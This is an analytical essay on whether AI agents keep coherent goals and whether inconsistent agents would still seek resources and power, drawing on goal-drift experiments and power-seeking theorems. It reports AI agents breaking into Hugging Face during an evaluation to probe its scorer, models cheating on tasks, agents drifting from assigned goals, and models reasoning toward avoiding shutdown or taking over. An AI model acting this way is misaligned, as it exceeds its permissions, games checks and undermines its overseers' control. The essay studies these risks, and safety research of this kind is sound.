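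Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that researchers should describe a model's values as a distribution, because no single ranking can capture them. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values from social psychology, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Each model's scores form a distribution with a center and a spread. They then varied the economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy in the prompt over five levels of pressure.

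The changes shifted the models' values in regular ways. Prompts about social norms shifted eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy shifted six. Models readily changed how much weight they gave to power, stimulation and pleasure, but hardly changed the weight they gave to benevolence. When models reasoned step by step, their answers responded 10 to 14 percent less to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy, but 13 percent more to risk.

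Zhang and colleagues show that models' stated values depend on the situation, but not all of these shifts are incoherent. Security matters more when a community is in danger, so a model that gives it more weight then is responding to a change in what is at stake, as a sensible person would.

They also claim that advanced models have "crystallized" into a narrow and stable set of values, but their own figures don't support this well. The models they class as closed had a wider average spread (0.159) than the open ones (0.110), which were mostly smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest spreads, at 0.480 and 0.453. Of all the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the exchange rates that varied most in the writing tasks.

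### Holding an assigned goal for many steps

Stating preferences on a questionnaire has no consequences for a model. To find out whether a model has a goal in the courier's sense, researchers have to watch what it does when something gets in the way.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, gave each model a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the model received emails and news articles that favored profit, though none told it to change its goal. In other runs, the assigned goal was profit and the pressure was toward lower emissions.

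The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no pressure. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They ran every condition with 20 random seeds. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A prompt that told the agent to pursue its goal and ignore everything else removed most of the drift.

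A model that drifts from its assigned goal can be consistently pursuing another one. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may move money out of polluting companies because it consistently prefers to. That would explain why the agents drifted further from the goal of profit than from the goal of low emissions, and why appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked better than blunt demands. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference came from the models' preferences or from the wording of the messages.

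In a harder test, the agent first had a temporary goal, such as building up the fund through profitable investments, before returning to its main goal of cutting emissions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents that drifted were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy unsuitable new ones.

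The researchers tested two explanations for the drift. Filler of the same length caused much less drift than the temporary goal did, suggesting that models don't just lose track of instructions that are far back in the text. The researchers then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, and drift rose as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant. Copying a pattern is an easy way to stay consistent when the task never changes, but it fails when the agent has to do something new.

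Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps. Their drift score at each step was

0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investment − unsuitable investment) / total budget

so a fund with 70 percent of its budget in suitable stocks and 30 percent in unsuitable ones scores 0.3.

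The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The goal in the system prompt was the same as before, but the record now showed another agent neglecting it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Several others seemed to recognize the right goal but pursued it poorly. In a test with a temporary goal, for example, many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered fully in every version of the trading test.

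A record can also make a model too persistent. In one experiment, researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions after a model had pursued profit for 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning usually switched. Continuing whatever the record shows would produce both this failure and the earlier ones, even in a model with no goal of its own.

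Models recovered from inherited drift much better in a simulated emergency room than in trading, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In the emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. The score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order, so with two patients of each kind, one wrong pair out of four gives 0.25. The tests used only five or ten random seeds, and every model had to choose between two clear goals, which is rare in real work.

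Clearer prompts gave some protection against drift. GPT-5 mini drifted when the instructions left it unclear whether the agent should also reinvest the money in its existing stocks, and stopped drifting when the researchers clarified this. But a model's tendency to put the operator's instructions above a user's did not predict whether it would drift. Some models also act differently when they judge that someone is testing them, so their steadiness in a simulation may not carry over to real use.

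An agent's drift from its goal may be harder to notice in more complicated work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this drift as the result of steps that each look reasonable at the time. Common agent systems try to prevent it by breaking a goal into smaller ones and checking the result before the agent stops, but that check may catch drift only after hours of wasted work. The paper's method instead trains a second agent to watch the first and correct it as it works. With this help, the whole system keeps its goal better than the model would alone.

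### Trying hard and lasting long

An agent can also fail at a goal because it doesn't use all of its ability. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had models gather information, reason and carry out plans in a simulated world of blocks. They tested each necessary skill separately, then measured goal-directedness as how much of that ability the model used on the whole task. For example, a model might measure and stack blocks well enough to build a 30-centimeter tower but build one of only 24 centimeters. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts changed it only moderately.

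In long tasks, models also have to recover from their mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. A model might misread a delivery date, conclude that something had gone badly wrong, and never return to the business. These collapses had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up.

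Models have since become much better at long tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

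That last figure is a lower limit, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it said its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The trend up to 16 hours is still strong evidence of sustained pursuit of a goal. Rare mistakes add up over a long task, so a model with a long horizon must make very few or notice and fix most of them.

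METR gives the model its goal and stops measuring when the task ends. A long time horizon is evidence that a model can pursue a goal during one task, including by finding another route when the first fails, but not that the goal lasts beyond the task. The trading experiments didn't test whether a goal outlasts its task either, because their agents kept a single record from beginning to end.

### The Hugging Face incident

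In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR published its investigation that August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* Of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

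Nobody had assigned the agents that aim, but it makes sense as a step toward their assigned goal in the evaluation. They pursued it beyond the limits of the evaluation, which is the kind of persistence that makes a goal dangerous. The agents were also in contact with one another, so their choices to join weren't 700 independent decisions. Menon and colleagues found that models readily take up what they see another agent doing, and something similar could have happened here on a larger scale.

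We can't tell from the total why 500 agents stayed out. Some may have judged the attack wrong, but others may have been busy with something else or never have learned of it. If agents with the same assignment did judge the attack differently, their disagreement didn't stop it, because 700 agents were enough. It is also unknown whether any of the agents that took part would have cared about the scorer in a different task. Even if their interest in it ended with the evaluation, it could still have led them to break into another company.

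## Whether inconsistent agents would still seek resources and power

People who worry about AI risk often respond to the hot mess theory by accepting that an agent's goals may change with the context. They still expect it to collect money, access and influence, because these help with nearly any goal. An agent that breaks into a company's servers during one task may still have the passwords during the next, even if it then wants something quite different.

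Jakub thinks instrumental convergence requires agents to be only somewhat coherent. If the US Congress or a randomly chosen person, two of the least coherent entries in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, were given the power to achieve almost anything, Jakub thinks either would still pursue useful intermediate goals effectively. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* likewise thinks that human levels of coherence would be enough for a second intelligent species to kill or confine people. However, both of Jakub's examples start with an agent that already has power, and the dispute is about whether an inconsistent agent would gather it.

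Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. In every context, the agent wants to bring something about.
2. The same few means, such as money, access to computers and staying switched on, help with most wants.
3. Means that the agent gains in one context remain available in the next.
4. The agent doesn't undo in one context what it gained in another.

If all four are true, an agent could want to sell shoes on Monday and cure a disease on Tuesday, raise money on both days, and grow steadily richer without having any lasting goal.

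### Why most settings favor survival

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the most careful support for the idea that the same means are useful for most goals. Turner and other colleagues had already proved that, in certain simple environments, staying alive and keeping options open is best for most possible goals. Their proof covered only agents that choose perfectly, and the 2022 paper extends the result to many agents that don't.

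Its main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in some order. There are six possible orders, and Turner and Tadepalli call the whole set the orbit of any one of them. Each order is a setting, an input that determines what the agent aims for.

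A Pac-Man who always picks the outcome with the highest number dies under two of the six settings and survives under the other four. In each deadly setting, death has the highest number. Swapping its number with the cherry's makes him choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes him choose the apple. Each deadly setting can therefore be turned into two settings in which he survives, and the two deadly settings never produce the same one.

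A decision procedure is retargetable, in this sense, if swaps like these can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. Call the small set A (death) and the larger set B (the cherry and the apple). Suppose that n different swaps each turn every setting that favors A into one that favors B, and never produce the same setting twice. Then in every orbit

(number of settings that favor B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favor A)

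where a setting "favors" a set if the agent is more likely to end up there. For Pac-Man, n is 2.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be sensible. A Pac-Man who always picks the outcome with the lowest number also survives under four of the six settings. One who ignores the numbers and picks an outcome at random survives two-thirds of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who goes left whatever his goal, because no setting changes his direction.

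It does apply to a noisy chooser. A Boltzmann chooser picks an outcome the way a language model picks its next token, with the outcomes' utilities in place of the tokens' scores. At a temperature of 1, the six settings give these results:

| Utility of death | Utilities of the two fruits | Number of settings | Chance that Pac-Man dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 2 | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 2 | 0.7% |
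| 10 | 5 and 0 | 2 | 99.3% |

The noisy Pac-Man almost always avoids death under four settings and almost always chooses it under the other two. Raising the temperature to 20 makes him more likely to survive than to die under all six, because his choice is then closer to a random pick among three outcomes, two of which are fruit. But he also dies between 25 and 33 percent of the time under the four settings where he almost always survived before.

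The result is weaker for satisficing agents, which accept any outcome that is good enough. Suppose Pac-Man picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. When death is worth 0, only the two fruits qualify and he survives. When death is worth 5 or 10, death and one fruit qualify, so he dies half the time. Survival is more likely than death under two settings, equally likely under four, and less likely under none. (A caption in the paper says two-thirds of the settings favor survival, but by the numbers above it, one-third do.) The theorem still holds because it ignores ties. So Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficing agents don't lean toward death, but such an agent may be equally likely to survive or die under most of its settings.

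### Wants and habits

The same theorem gives opposite predictions depending on whether a setting changes what the agent wants to bring about or only what it does. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose that every first move except down is fatal. If the settings assign numbers to the moves themselves, then for every setting that favors moving down, four others favor a fatal move, so most settings kill the player. If they assign numbers to where the player ends up, most settings favor moving down, because only a living player can reach the other rooms and collect their treasure.

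The reply to the hot mess theory works only if the agent has preferences about outcomes in each context. If contexts only trigger different habits, the agent has no reason to stay alive or gather money, though one of the habits might happen to have that effect.

Some writers on AI safety think that habits are a better model of what training produces than a single, fixed goal. On their view, a value is a tendency that training reinforced in certain situations and that similar situations bring out again. They argue that anyone who gives up the assumption of a fixed goal also has to rethink instrumental convergence, which might still appear, but not in the form that people derived from agents with permanent goals. They point out that fear, play and friendship helped animals to reproduce, yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake rather than as means to reproduction.

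The evolutionary example changes the worry more than it weakens it. If getting extra access to a computer system helped a model finish thousands of training tasks, the model might come to seek access whenever it can, even when access doesn't serve its current goal. This habit would persist through any change of goal. It would also be less adaptable than a plan, because the model might fail to recognize kinds of power that its training never included.

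Competence may also affect whether an agent seeks power. DQN, an early algorithm for learning to play video games, never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward could not have sent it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli expect that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is far easier to redirect. Suppose a player can get a key in the first room or a sword a few rooms away. An algorithm that can reach both will stay if the key is worth more and leave if the sword is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are often better because developers can direct them to more outcomes. If they are right, a system's tendency to seek power grows with its ability to reach different outcomes, and it can have that ability without being consistent.

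### One agent whose goal keeps changing

The theorem compares the settings of many possible agents that each have one setting, or the possible settings of one agent before anyone has chosen one. It does not cover a single agent whose setting changes from one context to the next, which is the kind of agent described in the reply to the hot mess theory.

The difference is largest when a loss is permanent. Suppose that Pac-Man chooses in ten contexts in a row, drawing his goal at random from the six settings each time, and always picks his favorite outcome. Most settings favor survival in every context, and he has a two-thirds chance of surviving each one, but his chance of surviving all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2 percent. A consistent Pac-Man, who draws a goal once and keeps it, has a 67 percent chance of surviving all ten.

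His chances improve if death is one outcome among many:

| Number of outcomes, including death | Survives ten contexts with one goal | Survives ten contexts with a new random goal each time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 2% |
| 11 | 91% | 39% |
| 101 | 99% | 91% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 99% |

These illustrations are not estimates for any real system, but they show when the reply is strong. If only one goal in a thousand would make an agent favor being switched off, the agent can change goals many times without adopting such a goal, but if one in three would, repeated changes nearly always end with the agent switched off.

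Real agents' goals are also unlikely to change at random. Suppose that Pac-Man, with his three outcomes, keeps his goal nine times out of ten and otherwise redraws it. His chance of surviving all ten contexts rises from 2 to about 49 percent. Trhlik and colleagues found that language models' rankings of outcomes moved only a little between writing tasks, so those models are closer to the agent that draws its goal once. Whether that helps them survive depends on the goal they start with. A model that is content to be switched off in one context will probably be content to be switched off in most others.

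A more basic difficulty is deciding how many outcomes there are. In the usual models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never return to the outside world. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor going there.

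This leaves defenders of the theorems with two unwelcome choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what it would do.

Dreamland would invalidate the last row of the table. If an agent has 1,000 possible outcomes in the outside world and 1,000 in Dreamland, and draws a new goal in each context, it has about a 0.1 percent chance of staying outside through ten contexts. A defender of the theorems could fairly answer that an agent with a goal in the outside world, such as selling shoes, has no use for Dreamland's sheep, however many there are. But that answer requires knowing what the agent wants, and the theorems were appealing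 because they seemed to work without that knowledge.

### Whether gains last

Resources and power are usually easier to recover than a life, but they still have to last until the next context to be useful there. A chatbot that keeps no record of its conversations has nothing to pass on, while an agent with a bank account, a server and a file of notes can pass on a lot if the notes explain how to use the account and the server. Whether an agent has any of these depends largely on its developers and users.

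The agent must also leave some resources unspent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general proof that power is useful, and the proof shows why this is a problem for inconsistent agents. Tarsney defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and can get others too. Tarsney proves that when one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the option that offers more. If that option extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

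These agents are certain that their utilities will never change. Decision theory usually assumes this, but the assumption rules out the agents at issue here. Suppose an agent has $100 that it can spend on today's goal or invest to have $150 tomorrow. If its goal changes by then, it will spend the money on something worthless by today's standards. If the chance that it keeps its goal is q, investing is worth $150 × q to it today, so it should invest only if q is more than two-thirds. An agent that expects its goal to change by tomorrow therefore has good reason to spend everything now.

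An agent with inconsistent goals might try to stop its current goal from changing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires, and found that instrumental rationality gives it some bias toward preserving them. Bostrom also expected agents to protect their final goals. An agent could also commit its money to its current goal, as people do when they set up a trust. If either approach succeeded, the agent's resources would keep serving the same goal, so it would no longer be inconsistent in the way that matters here.

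An agent that doesn't notice its own inconsistency would invest the $100, since it assumes it will want the same thing tomorrow, and the next context would inherit $150. So the reply to the hot mess theory is strongest for agents that don't foresee their changes of goal and weakest for those that know how much their goals change. It is also strong for agents whose goals overlap so much between contexts that saving money for a later one is nearly as good as spending it now.

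### When one context undoes another

Suppose that gains do last and that the agent sometimes loses what it gained. Over 10,000 steps, each step adds one unit of resources with a probability of 55 percent and removes one otherwise. The average total is 10,000 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of about 100. The reply is so plausible because independent errors largely cancel over a long run, so the agent practically never ends with a net loss.

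This calculation treats every step as independent of the others. For an agent whose judgments depend on context, steps in the same context tend to go the same way. If contexts last m steps each, and the correlation between two steps in the same context is ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With contexts of 100 steps, the results are:

| Steps within a context | Correlation | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance of a net loss |
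|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | practically none |
| Chance of a gain varies by context, typically from about 39 to 71 percent | 0.1 | 1,000 | 330 | about 0.1% |
| All go the same way | 1 | 1,000 | 995 | about 13% |

If each context lasts 1,000 steps and all its steps go the same way, there are only ten contexts. The standard deviation is then about 3,150 and the chance of a net loss is 26 percent. Dependence on context leaves the average gain at 1,000 but makes the result less certain, because ten contexts give the agent far fewer chances to average out its losses than 10,000 separate steps do. Over a longer run with more contexts, the average gain would again outweigh the random variation.

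That is true only if the losses are about the same size as the gains. Suppose an agent gains 10 units in 98 percent of contexts but gives away everything it owns in the other 2 percent. However long it runs, it will hold about 490 units on average, so the rare contexts limit how much it can accumulate.

An agent may also seek a resource or power in one context and give it up in another. The agent with two prices for an hour wants money in both contexts, but a company's assistant might open supplier accounts when it handles purchasing and close them when it handles security, so its access would not necessarily grow.

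### From useful means to the pursuit of power

The argument so far has assumed that if something would help an agent, the agent will pursue it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Gallow also distinguishes the value of power to an agent from whether the agent will pursue it.

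Thorstad has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An artificial agent might similarly find power useful but not seek it when doing so conflicts with its other values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its rivals, since it may place some value on the welfare of their people.

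This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from the usefulness of resources and power alone, but it is less reassuring when the agent's restraint depends on context. Suppose an agent's scruples hold in 99 percent of contexts, and each context offers a serious opportunity to misuse power. Over 100 randomly chosen contexts, the agent has about a 63 percent chance of at least one lapse. Even one lapse would matter, however well the agent behaved otherwise. For this reason, one commenter on Jakub's notes thought that incoherence would make AI harder to align.

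The damage from one lapse depends on what the agent can finish before the context changes. Breaking into another company might take an evening. Disempowering humanity would presumably take a long campaign, and an agent that regains its scruples the next day might abandon the campaign or confess. So inconsistency makes a single harmful act more likely than the agent's good average behavior would suggest, but it makes a sustained takeover harder.

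Thorstad also questions the inference from permuted goals to real agents. The theorems show that most rearrangements of an agent's values favor avoiding shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Suppose someone puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show that the person could easily have become one. Listing more crimes the person might have committed increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't strengthen the inference. An agent's values depend on how it learns and what it learns from.

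Turner and Tadepalli offer a reason to take the rearrangements seriously. They speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable agent, so the reward would act as the setting. But then the result depends on which rewards developers choose, and developers don't choose them at random. Thorstad complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, when people want to know how agents will behave given the choices designers make.

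An agent whose goals change with context has several settings in the course of its work, so some of the rearrangements are more than hypothetical. The theorems therefore apply to it in a way they don't apply to Thorstad's law-abiding pedestrian. But a few related settings are far from a random sample of an orbit, and the theorems don't show which settings the contexts will produce.

Thorstad describes a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that capable models won't pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize the problem when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what a model does while working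 on a task. OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks, yet it also gave the right answer when METR asked about the cheating.

Gallow's results also limit what follows when nobody knows an agent's goals. As Thorstad reports them, the results support only three tendencies in an agent with random desires: toward preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less to chance. None of these is a tendency to gain power over people. Removing humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow's agent follows ordinary expected utility theory, so in a discussion of an earlier draft Gallow invited critics to object to how he assigns probabilities to possible desires. That seems the right place to object, because someone who thinks training will produce ambitious goals much more often than modest ones can accept everything Gallow proves and still expect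 AI systems to seek power.

Tarsney sees some truth in the idea that power is useful by default, but he is cautious about using it to predict behavior. He proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent has two options. One lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

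| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option offers more power by both agents' standards. An agent that is easy to please in some contexts and hard to please in others would switch between the two kinds of power, perhaps giving up one to get the other. So the premise that the same means help with most goals can fail even when the agent wants some kind of power in every context.

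The difficulty shrinks as the available power approaches total control. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would get its favorite, so no other option could serve its goal better. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This matters especially for inconsistent agents, because in every context they would rank such power at least as high as any other option, even if they would use it differently from one context to another. In each context, they would still have to weigh the risk of failing and the value of what they already had.

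Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking more of it is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. In that world, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. He adds that the exact odds may not matter much to people worried about catastrophe, since a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming enough. He leaves open the harder question of how likely such an agent would be to seek power if its chance of success were small and the consequences of failure were severe.
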